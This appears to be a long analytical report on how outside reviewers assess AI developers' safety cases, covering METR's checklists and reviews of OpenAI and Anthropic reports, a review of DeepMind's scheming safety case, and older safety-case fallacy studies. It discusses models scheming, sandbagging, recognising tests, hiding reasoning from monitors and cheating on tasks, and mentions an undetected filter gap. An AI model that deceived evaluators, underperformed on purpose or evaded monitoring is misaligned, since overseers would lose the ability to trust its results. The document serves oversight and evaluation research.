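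A developer's staff already have most of these facts, so reporting them takes little work. Checking a report against the list takes longer. Reed and colleagues had two analysts separately judge most of the tests on every criterion and write down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to comment. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, so STREAM gives credit if a third party attests to what the report leaves out.

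STREAM's first version does not cover red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or trials that measure how much a model helps people. Both standards assess how complete a report is, not whether it supports a particular claim. The company could document its puzzle test perfectly, with the release number, the settings and a sample question, and still wrongly cite it for a claim about office networks. A complete report makes this mistake easier to see, but someone still has to compare the report with the claim.

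### Asking the developer

Outside testers cannot discover some of the relevant facts themselves. METR can measure how well a model does on its tasks, but it cannot tell from the results whether the developer trained the model in a way that would make the results misleading, or whether the developer's staff have a tool that would double the score.

In 2025, METR began to write down such assumptions and ask the developer about them. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". According to METR, the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

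METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. It published its assumptions next to summaries of OpenAI's answers. Four of the five pairs appear here, slightly shortened.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information or otherwise make METR's results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
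| The model's ability to underperform deliberately or tamper with evidence is not a large jump over existing models | The capabilities METR measured fit the trend, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agree with the evidence OpenAI's researchers have | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts the core results, and has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
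| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |

For the remaining assumption, about how fast models might improve, METR reports only that OpenAI shared confidential information.

The two columns are side by side, so a reader can compare them like a claim and a test report, and they do not match perfectly. The assertion about training rules out "direct" pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, while the assumption covers any training that would have encouraged hiding. "Some human oversight" could mean one person glancing at hundreds of actions. The assertion about monitoring refers to GPT-5, but the assumption is about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The different model name may be shorthand,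 or wording left over from the earlier evaluation, but a reviewer should ask about differences like this.

The practice takes little effort, and readers can learn from it what METR's conclusions depend on, though not whether OpenAI's answers are correct. METR states that it assumed the answers were true and did not verify them, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Even an honest developer can be mistaken, or unaware of a problem that nobody has looked for.

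When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to a later version of the questionnaire. It also gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up the Codex harness. With that access, METR could check some differences in version and configuration itself.

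## What did outside reviewers find in AI companies' safety cases?

METR's questionnaires help a reviewer learn what a company's documents leave out. Among published work, the April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show most clearly what reviewers find when they compare the documents with the claims.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

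DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind drew a diagram of its claims and released its tests for others to run, whereas many companies leave readers to piece such an argument together from a system card. The six reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, call the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points.

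The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness means, roughly, that the model knows facts about itself and its deployment, can use them to get things done, and looks for more. Stealth means acting without its overseers noticing, and DeepMind put the necessary level at that of the most skilled humans.
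2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported step 1 with published research and a comparison with human employees. For step 2, it used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If step 1 is right, the model is safe as long as it lacks at least one of the two abilities, which makes step 2 much easier to establish. Suppose DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two abilities are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96%. But if either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, the model would have to lack both to be safe, and the chance of that is 64%.

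The reviewers thought DeepMind should have argued that the model lacks both situational awareness and the ability to hide its actions. A model with little situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and a model that can't hide its actions might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

### Sources that supported something weaker

DeepMind's diagram gives "expert consensus" as the evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness. The paper cites two sources for this, and Barrett and colleagues read both.

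Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report describes how a model could learn to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers accept that the report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but it does not establish how much is required or how to measure it. A 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also links situational awareness to deception. But it discusses other failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its training rewards it, and DeepMind's paper omits these failures.

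DeepMind cites three more papers on how much situational awareness a dangerous model would need. Two of them mainly measure situational awareness and do not identify a dangerous level, and the reviewers thought the third gave only partial support. The reviewers concluded that the sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind needed the stronger claim that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm, which the sources do not establish even if they are all correct.

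The omitted failures matter because DeepMind's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which also covers harm without scheming. They would be irrelevant if DeepMind had claimed only that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other kinds of harm. Narrowing it would resolve the omission, but DeepMind would still have to justify the "basic" level.

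DeepMind's comparison with employees had less evidence. DeepMind claimed that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. From this, DeepMind inferred that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human.

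The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, but they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks even when nobody is hiding it, and a saboteur could presumably make such a change on purpose.

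The Knight Capital example also has a relevance gap, because the $460 million loss is less than half the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage does meet this threshold, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen. It is less clear whether the outage counts against what DeepMind meant, since another of the company's papers describes severe harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

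### Eleven tests of about three abilities

Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests among DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness. Nine shared one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't complete its task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved a broken tool and one involved information in log files.

Nine failures on the same kind of problem are much weaker evidence than nine failures on different kinds, because any doubt about that kind of problem applies to all nine results. A model could also fail all nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss any awareness a model builds up over many conversations.

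The five tests of stealth were more varied, but the reviewers thought only two gave the claim meaningful support. A third was a long task that a model could fail through poor planning. They considered the other two weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought it measured persuasion more than stealth.

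They then rated how well the results supported successively stronger claims, on a five-level scale that ran from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks that ability | Weak | Weak |

The reviewers gave no likelihood ratios because they considered the necessary estimates highly subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They also thought the real disagreement was about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

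The ratings fall to "weak" partly because DeepMind mainly tested the model without its surrounding software. The reviewers' own description of the deployed system has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the work. The tests covered one of them, the language model itself. In deployment, instructions and stored notes could give the model information it would otherwise have to work out, and a series of steps could cause harm even if each one looked harmless to a monitor. Ariane's engineers made the opposite omission when they simulated the new flights without the real guidance unit.

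DeepMind acknowledged that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, but the reviewers objected that it gave no argument for ruling this out. Sandbagging could undermine a test of situational awareness in particular, because a model with enough situational awareness might recognise the test and fail on purpose.

Some of the reviewers' other demands are harder to meet. They point out that safety-critical industries often require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. Probably no developer of a large AI model could meet that standard today. The reviewers acknowledge that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field rather than anything peculiar to DeepMind.

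### Doubts that DeepMind had already listed

The review's appendix lists 20 defeaters, and Barrett and colleagues mark ten as already noted by DeepMind. The company had written that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that its human results for comparison were few and noisy, and that AI agents might work too fast for their overseers. It had also said that economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee a model less strictly than it oversees its staff.

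DeepMind regarded these doubts as important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Listing limitations is useful to readers, but the top claim was still worded as "could not", so anyone who read only the diagram would have seen a stronger claim than the abstract's "almost certainly incapable".

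It was already known that the tests might not generalise. The review's own findings include overlap among the nine tests, cited papers that make weaker claims than the ones they are cited for, and a lack of threat modelling.

How much these faults matter also depends on what the safety case was for. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the safety case when reporting that an experimental version of the model had not reached an alert threshold, which suggests that DeepMind used it in deciding on release. But the company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had supported a release or was research, and they judged it by the standards for a release.

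That choice affects some criticisms more than others. The review criticises DeepMind for omitting things that a research paper doesn't need, such as a hazard log or a list of the teams that will use the model. But a citation that supports only a weaker claim than the one it is cited for is a fault in a research paper too.

DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not include a response from the company to the individual findings.

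### How METR rates Anthropic's reports

METR had much more contact with the developer. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, it received unpublished material and could question staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) introduced a rating scheme that it kept, with small changes, for the two reviews that followed in March and May 2026. METR rates each major claim on three points:

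- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explains the evidence clearly, or leaves ambiguities that it could easily resolve.
- **Analytical rigor:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is realistic about how strong it is.
- **Agreement:** whether METR believes the claim, on the evidence in the report or from elsewhere.

METR rates information and rigor "sufficient" when it finds at most minor issues. It uses "significant issue(s)" ("non-critical" in the 2025 review) for a problem that makes a claim meaningfully uncertain but does not affect the report's key conclusion, and "critical" for one that would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. None of the three reviews used the "critical" rating.

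| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agree |
| March 2026 | The same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agree |
| May 2026 | There is very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model from the company, will cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agree |

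The agreement column makes the reports look better supported than METR thought they were, because several of METR's objections were about whether the evidence was relevant to the claim. In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, citing as part of its evidence that people could trick the model with hidden instructions and bypass its safeguards with a simple prompt. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about reliability. A model that is easy to trick may still be reliable at complex tasks, just as a skilled accountant may fall for a fraudulent email.

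Anthropic cited trials in which auditors had found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. This did not surprise METR, because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. The trials showed little about whether the same auditors would catch the rare or subtle faults that METR was worried about.

In March 2026, METR made a similar objection to a result about reasoning that humans can't follow. Anthropic had studied such reasoning in mathematics and expected the result to generalise, since mathematics should be one of the fields where it helps most. METR doubted this and thought a model might gain more from hiding simple thoughts that a monitor could otherwise catch, such as a decision to cheat on a task.

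In its March review, METR objected mainly to the tests of whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous aims. Many used artificial scenarios that METR expected models could recognise as tests. A badly behaved model that recognised the test could then produce the same result as a well-behaved one. METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often the model recognised tests and how its behaviour changed when it did.

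METR had its own reasons for thinking that the tests could miss things. While measuring the models' capabilities, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it used different software for the two models and checked them differently. METR rated its agreement as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's assessment.

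### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4.6 could not do AI research by itself. Its models had reached the ceiling of most of its tests for this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed it could.

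Five of the 16 had first answered otherwise. Three had called this likely and two had thought it already possible, according to the model's system card, as quoted by METR. Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

In March, METR wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers. By May, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question again. The company said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to counting this as a negative answer.

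| | Likely or already possible | Unlikely | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 0 | 15 | 1 |

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure, but thought employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. Following up only on the worrying answers is a problem even without pressure. If some people misread the question as an easier one and others as a harder one, the follow-ups correct only the mistakes that make the model look too capable.

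The answer options mattered more, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every employee had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have reported the same 0 of 16. So the result cannot show that staff thought the chance was very low.

The survey's wording may also have pushed the answers downwards. Employees saw at the start that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these issues and the small number of respondents minor.

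METR's more serious doubt was whether staff can judge such things at all. After running randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it was sceptical that people answer survey questions about this accurately. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do.

METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, use more neutral language, record how much respondents had used the model, and either add an option such as "<1% chance" or accept any percentage. These changes would make the survey a better measure of what staff believe, but Anthropic would still need other evidence to find out whether those beliefs are correct. For that, METR suggested tracking how quickly the company's algorithms become more efficient.

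### A conclusion that METR accepted for other reasons

The survey was the start of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff think it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.
2. The model therefore can't replace one.
3. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
4. It therefore can't fully automate research in other important fields.
5. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

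METR found significant issues in several of these steps. The survey could not rule out the ability in step 2. To get from step 3 to step 4, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of human experts in each field.

Step 5 does not follow from the claim that full automation is out of reach. METR describes a case where AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the research direction. AI research would not be fully automated, but it could still speed up enormously and create the same dangers.

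METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but called the evidence in the original report "inadequate to establish this". METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied solely on that report. But it also had its own tests of the model, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any key field.

The lack of reports is reasonable evidence, because a model that automated a whole field of science would be hard to overlook once the public had access to it. But this evidence became available only after Anthropic released the model, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to release it.

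The May review's rating scheme can also understate serious gaps in the report. An issue counts as "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the conclusion, so a serious gap may not get that rating if evidence from outside the report supports the conclusion. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence, it would probably have requested much more information and rated some issues "critical" if the answers did not help enough. Someone who looked only at the tables would see "Agree" and no critical issues, and could easily conclude that Anthropic had proved its case.

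### What answers and revisions removed

Anthropic revised all three reports in response to METR, or was about to when METR published its review. METR (2026) published two versions of its March review, one for each version of Anthropic's report, and recommends reading the review of the original. It did the same in May.

| Review | Issues removed through revisions | Issues that private answers settled or reduced |
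|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The total fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, though some of the final ones were new | Anthropic addressed some, but METR gives no count |
| March 2026 | 2 significant and 6 minor | 3 minor issues settled and 1 significant issue reduced to minor |
| May 2026 | 1 significant and 1 minor, on the expectation that Anthropic would revise the report | None listed, though private information made METR more confident |

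The two significant issues removed in March were that Anthropic had considered mainly one stage of training as a source of dangerous aims, when other stages might also produce them, and that it had not stated clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. After the revision, METR raised its analytical rigor rating for the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous aims, from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient". Its ratings of the other three general claims stayed the same.

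Both May removals concerned the survey. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements staff had been asked to imagine. These corrections made the report more accurate about the survey but did not address METR's doubts about the survey's value.

A company can resolve a reviewer's objection privately and leave other readers without the evidence. In March, METR withdrew an objection to Anthropic's account of why its new model refused safety research less often, because the company had explained the cause in private. The public had only the original claim and METR's assurance that the explanation was adequate. In another case, Anthropic published the missing information in its revised report.

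Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological faults, and that the true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments.

The most useful correction, in 2025, concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning directly, the model may learn to leave unwelcome thoughts out of it, and their absence becomes weaker evidence of good aims. Anthropic first answered in METR's questionnaire that its training had applied a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

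METR also tried to check the company's questionnaire answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the new models.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July, and says a month now seems like quite a long time.

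*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. A test of how well a filter works is not evidence that the filter is switched on everywhere it should be.

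The rating for automated research remained "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best tests in this area had reached their ceiling. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the tests no longer detected improvements in the models. Anthropic had already turned to the staff survey in February for this reason.

Anthropic had also rewritten two of its thresholds. The one for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who compares "below the threshold" in the two reports would therefore be comparing different claims, and the August finding might well have met the old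 threshold. There may still be good reasons for the new wording, since a threshold should mark the point at which the danger changes.

METR reviewed the section on misalignment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request an outside review, but Mowshowitz and The Next Web noted that it had not done so.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR had meanwhile begun to write its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how staff control them. METR chose the claims as well as checking the evidence, so it did not have to start from a developer's question.

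In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

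The terms of publication have changed along the way.

| Arrangement | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic | Review the text for confidential information; it changed nothing |
| METR's March and May 2026 reviews of Anthropic | Require redactions or veto publication; METR reworded one minor issue in March and nothing in May |
| METR's assessment of four companies | Approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, with no editorial control |
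| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic never used its veto over the March and May reviews, and METR says the wording it changed was not important to its main conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may soften a criticism in advance, and readers cannot tell when this has happened. Anthropic's new terms remove this concern for the six METR staff, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

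Employee-level access should help most with mismatches that are not visible in documents. Someone inside the company may be able to check which release the testers used, or whether a filter was running. For the survey, METR learned about the unanswered question only because Anthropic told it, and knew about the follow-up conversations only from summaries. An assessor with inside access could ask the sixteen employees what they had meant, if the agreed scope allowed it.

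OpenAI's right to request a delay may matter more than it seems. METR reviewed the February report from early March to late April, and by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

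## How common is the fault, and how reliably is it detected?

The reviews of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety cases all found relevance gaps, but they cover only two companies, which were not chosen at random. To work out how common the fault is, researchers would need a representative sample of safety cases, a count of all the links between evidence and claims in them, and a reliable way to tell good links from bad ones. Most safety cases are confidential, so researchers have studied the few they could get, and the most careful count so far seems to be 20 years old.

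### Two reviewers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in published safety cases. They found eight public safety cases, from fields including air traffic control, rail and nuclear engineering, and chose three whose layout let non-experts follow the argument. Two of the team read all three separately, highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty and wrote down why. They then agreed on which comments described real faults.

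One case argued that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them, which would make room for more flights. Another argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a safety case covering all of European airspace. In the two aviation cases, the reviewers read only the main GSN diagrams, which filled nine pages in one case and two in the other. The waste case was 22 pages of text.

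Each cell below gives the number of faults reviewer A marked, the number reviewer B marked, and the combined number after they removed duplicates and settled disagreements.

| Kind of fault | Aircraft separation | Waste storage | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5, 15, 16 | none | none |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3, 0, 3 | none | none |
| Red herring | 1, 0, 1 | none | 4, 0, 4 |
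| Ambiguous or misleading language | 2, 2, 4 | none | 2, 6, 6 |
| Generalising from too little | 4, 0, 4 | none | none |
| Omitting key evidence | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |
| Assuming the whole is safe because its parts are | none | none | 2, 2, 2 |
| Arguing from ignorance | none | 1, 0, 0 | none |
| Total | 15, 18, 29 | 3, 0, 2 | 10, 8, 14 |

"Using the wrong reasons" is the fault type closest to a relevance gap, and 16 of the 29 faults in the aircraft separation case were of this kind. One part of that case claims that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid, but only one of its four premises bears on this claim. The other three state that somebody has specified various aspects of the training programme, which doesn't show that the programme teaches crews the right things.

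All but one of these 16 faults repeated a single inference. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, which is why B's count is 15 and A's is 5. If the repeated inference counts only once, the 29 faults become 15, and the number involving relevance (wrong reasons, wrong conclusions and red herrings) falls from 20 to 6. Which figure is better depends on the question, because 15 claims in the case lacked proper support, but the writers may have made the mistake only once and copied it.

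The two reviewers found mostly different faults in the aircraft separation case. When the repeated inference is counted once, reviewer A found 12 faults and reviewer B found four, and that inference was the only one they both found. They later agreed that all 15 were faults, so each had missed faults that they accepted once the other pointed them out. Greenwell and colleagues had used two reviewers to find more faults rather than to measure agreement, but they considered the difference significant. They thought reviewer A may have found a greater variety because of more experience with logic. In the waste case, reviewer A also flagged an apparent argument from ignorance that both reviewers later decided was sound.

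The study can't show how common the fault is in general. The team expected to find faults, and they chose the three cases for convenience from the few that were public. Both aviation cases were preliminary. The team did not count the sound links, so the share of bad links is unknown. They may also have missed some relevance gaps, because they examined the arguments rather than the reports behind them.

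The team used what it had learned to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, and planned controlled trials of the list. Students and professional engineers, some with the list and some without, would mark the faulty arguments in a set of safety arguments. It is unclear whether these trials took place. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* later discussed how well people spot fallacies in safety cases, and the only results it cited were those of the two reviewers from 2006.

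### What later studies counted

Gohar and colleagues searched much more widely for their 2025 list of defeaters, covering papers from 2004 to 2024. They often found papers that contained part of a safety case but mentioned no doubts about it, and they excluded these. This left ten papers, including some of their own work on drones, and six safety arguments. Every argument in the sample contains defeaters because the researchers selected for them. This suited their purpose of listing the kinds of defeater that exist, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate how many safety cases have one.

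Their list shows why the fault would be difficult to count. It includes "using the wrong reasons", with the example of calling a drone safe because it has a high-resolution camera. It also includes "faulty analogy", with the example of assuming that a four-rotor drone will complete a mission because a fixed-wing drone did, despite their different configurations. Another entry, "data drift", covers wind conditions that change after measurement, which makes the evidence out of date. Counting only the faults labelled as irrelevant reasons would miss the last two.

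The closest thing to a count for AI companies measures how completely they report their tests. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria in their summary, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven.

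A single test usually met far fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

One of the seven criteria that nobody met is that the company must state which results would have changed its conclusion. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether the company would have accepted any score as reassuring.

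These three reports were among the most detailed at the time. Reed and colleagues considered only companies that had promised to test for these dangers and had published enough to compare, and took one report from each. Some other companies had released no report on their leading model, or too little to include. The results are therefore probably better than the industry average for spring 2025. But they may be worse than current practice, because STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote the reports, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. Even a completely reported test can be irrelevant to the claim it is cited for.

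In a June 2025 post for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman addressed relevance more directly by examining whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic explain why their test results mean that their models are safe, and concluded that they usually don't. The post covers what each company published about biological and cyber dangers, so there were six explanations to judge.

| | Biological dangers | Cyber dangers |
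|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 matched or beat experts on most tests; no explanation of why it was still below the danger level | One system solved 70% of professional-level challenges; no statement of what score would be dangerous |
| Google DeepMind | Six multiple-choice tests; no comparison with people | Scores low enough to suggest safety; no threshold |
| Anthropic | Thresholds for many tests; mostly no account of what they mean | Opus 4 did better than a model that had already passed two of three network tests; unclear why this was safe |

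A reader could supply the missing reason for Google DeepMind's cyber tests, because a model that fails nearly all of them probably isn't dangerous. But the scores on OpenAI's biological tests seemed to suggest that the model might be dangerous.

The post also describes a set of biology questions on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached the ceiling. In its report on that model, Anthropic wrote that it therefore no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, the company gave results on the test again, said that the new models were below the threshold, and did not mention the earlier warning.

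The post is one writer's reading of three companies' reports, without a fixed scoring method, and a company that doesn't publish its reasons may still have good ones. The post and the STREAM comparison both find that companies rarely say what would change their minds. But they mostly cover the same models from the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

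### How well do people catch it?

The 2006 reviewers were researchers reviewing other people's systems. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, Kuramitsu (2015) tried having the people involved in a system review each other's arguments. The system was ASPEN, a website where university students in Japan wrote and submitted programming exercises. A software firm developed it, an engineer at a second firm operated it, and an instructor at another university used it for teaching. Kuramitsu owned the service and often had to settle disputes between the developer and the operator.

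The operator raised nine objections to the developer's part of the case before the service opened. One concerned a claim that the system would never lose students' work. The developer's evidence was that ASPEN stored the work in a version-control repository. This does not show that the work would survive a disk failure. It was too late to change the storage, so the operator agreed to make regular backups.

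Then the operator wrote the part of the case about running the service, and the reviewers were much less critical. The instructor and Kuramitsu asked for a help desk but raised no other objections. The operator claimed that the servers could scale out, meaning that more machines could share the load as traffic grew, but had never tested this with real traffic. The server later went down in the middle of a class, and it took three weeks to find out that traffic had risen too quickly for the servers to scale.

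The case also had a mistake at the very top. It assumed 100 students working from home, with at most five connected at the same time. A class of about 40 was well within the limit of 100, but all the students connected at once. Everybody had read this assumption without asking whether it described a classroom.

Kuramitsu attributes the difference between the two reviews to expertise. The operator knew how such systems fail, and would have had to deal with the consequences of poor development. The instructor had just as much reason to care whether the service worked but did not know enough to question the operator's claims. This fits the experience with the Nimrod, where the air and ground crews knew how the hot pipe was used but did not see the safety case. Kuramitsu reports only one case, though, and ASPEN was not safety-critical. Nobody had a full list of the faults in the case, so the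 nine objections could cover most of them or only a few.

Experts may also disagree about whether a given doubt, or "defeater", is any good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed two safety experts' ratings of about 170 defeaters that a language model had generated for two safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other was for the system that protects CERN's particle collider from its own beams. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

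Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each expert used each score. The figure was lowest when the experts scored how well the defeaters about the cruise control explained why the flaw mattered. They gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, but both experts gave most defeaters the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

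The result is a little less alarming than it looks, because the experts mostly disagreed about whether an explanation was specific or generic. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who wants to test reviewers. If experts can't agree on which doubts are good, the tester has no reliable answers to compare the reviewers' work with.

### What software can check without understanding the claim

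Some researchers have tried to avoid these disagreements by translating safety arguments into formal logic, so that a computer can check them. Graydon's survey found 20 papers that proposed this. Six stated or implied that a mechanical check would justify more confidence in the argument's conclusion, and none provided substantial evidence that it would.

A proof checker finds formal fallacies, such as using the conclusion as a premise. These are faults that would still be visible if every term in the argument were replaced with a meaningless symbol. A proof checker cannot find faults that depend on what the terms mean. Graydon gives a computer the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and the computer proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

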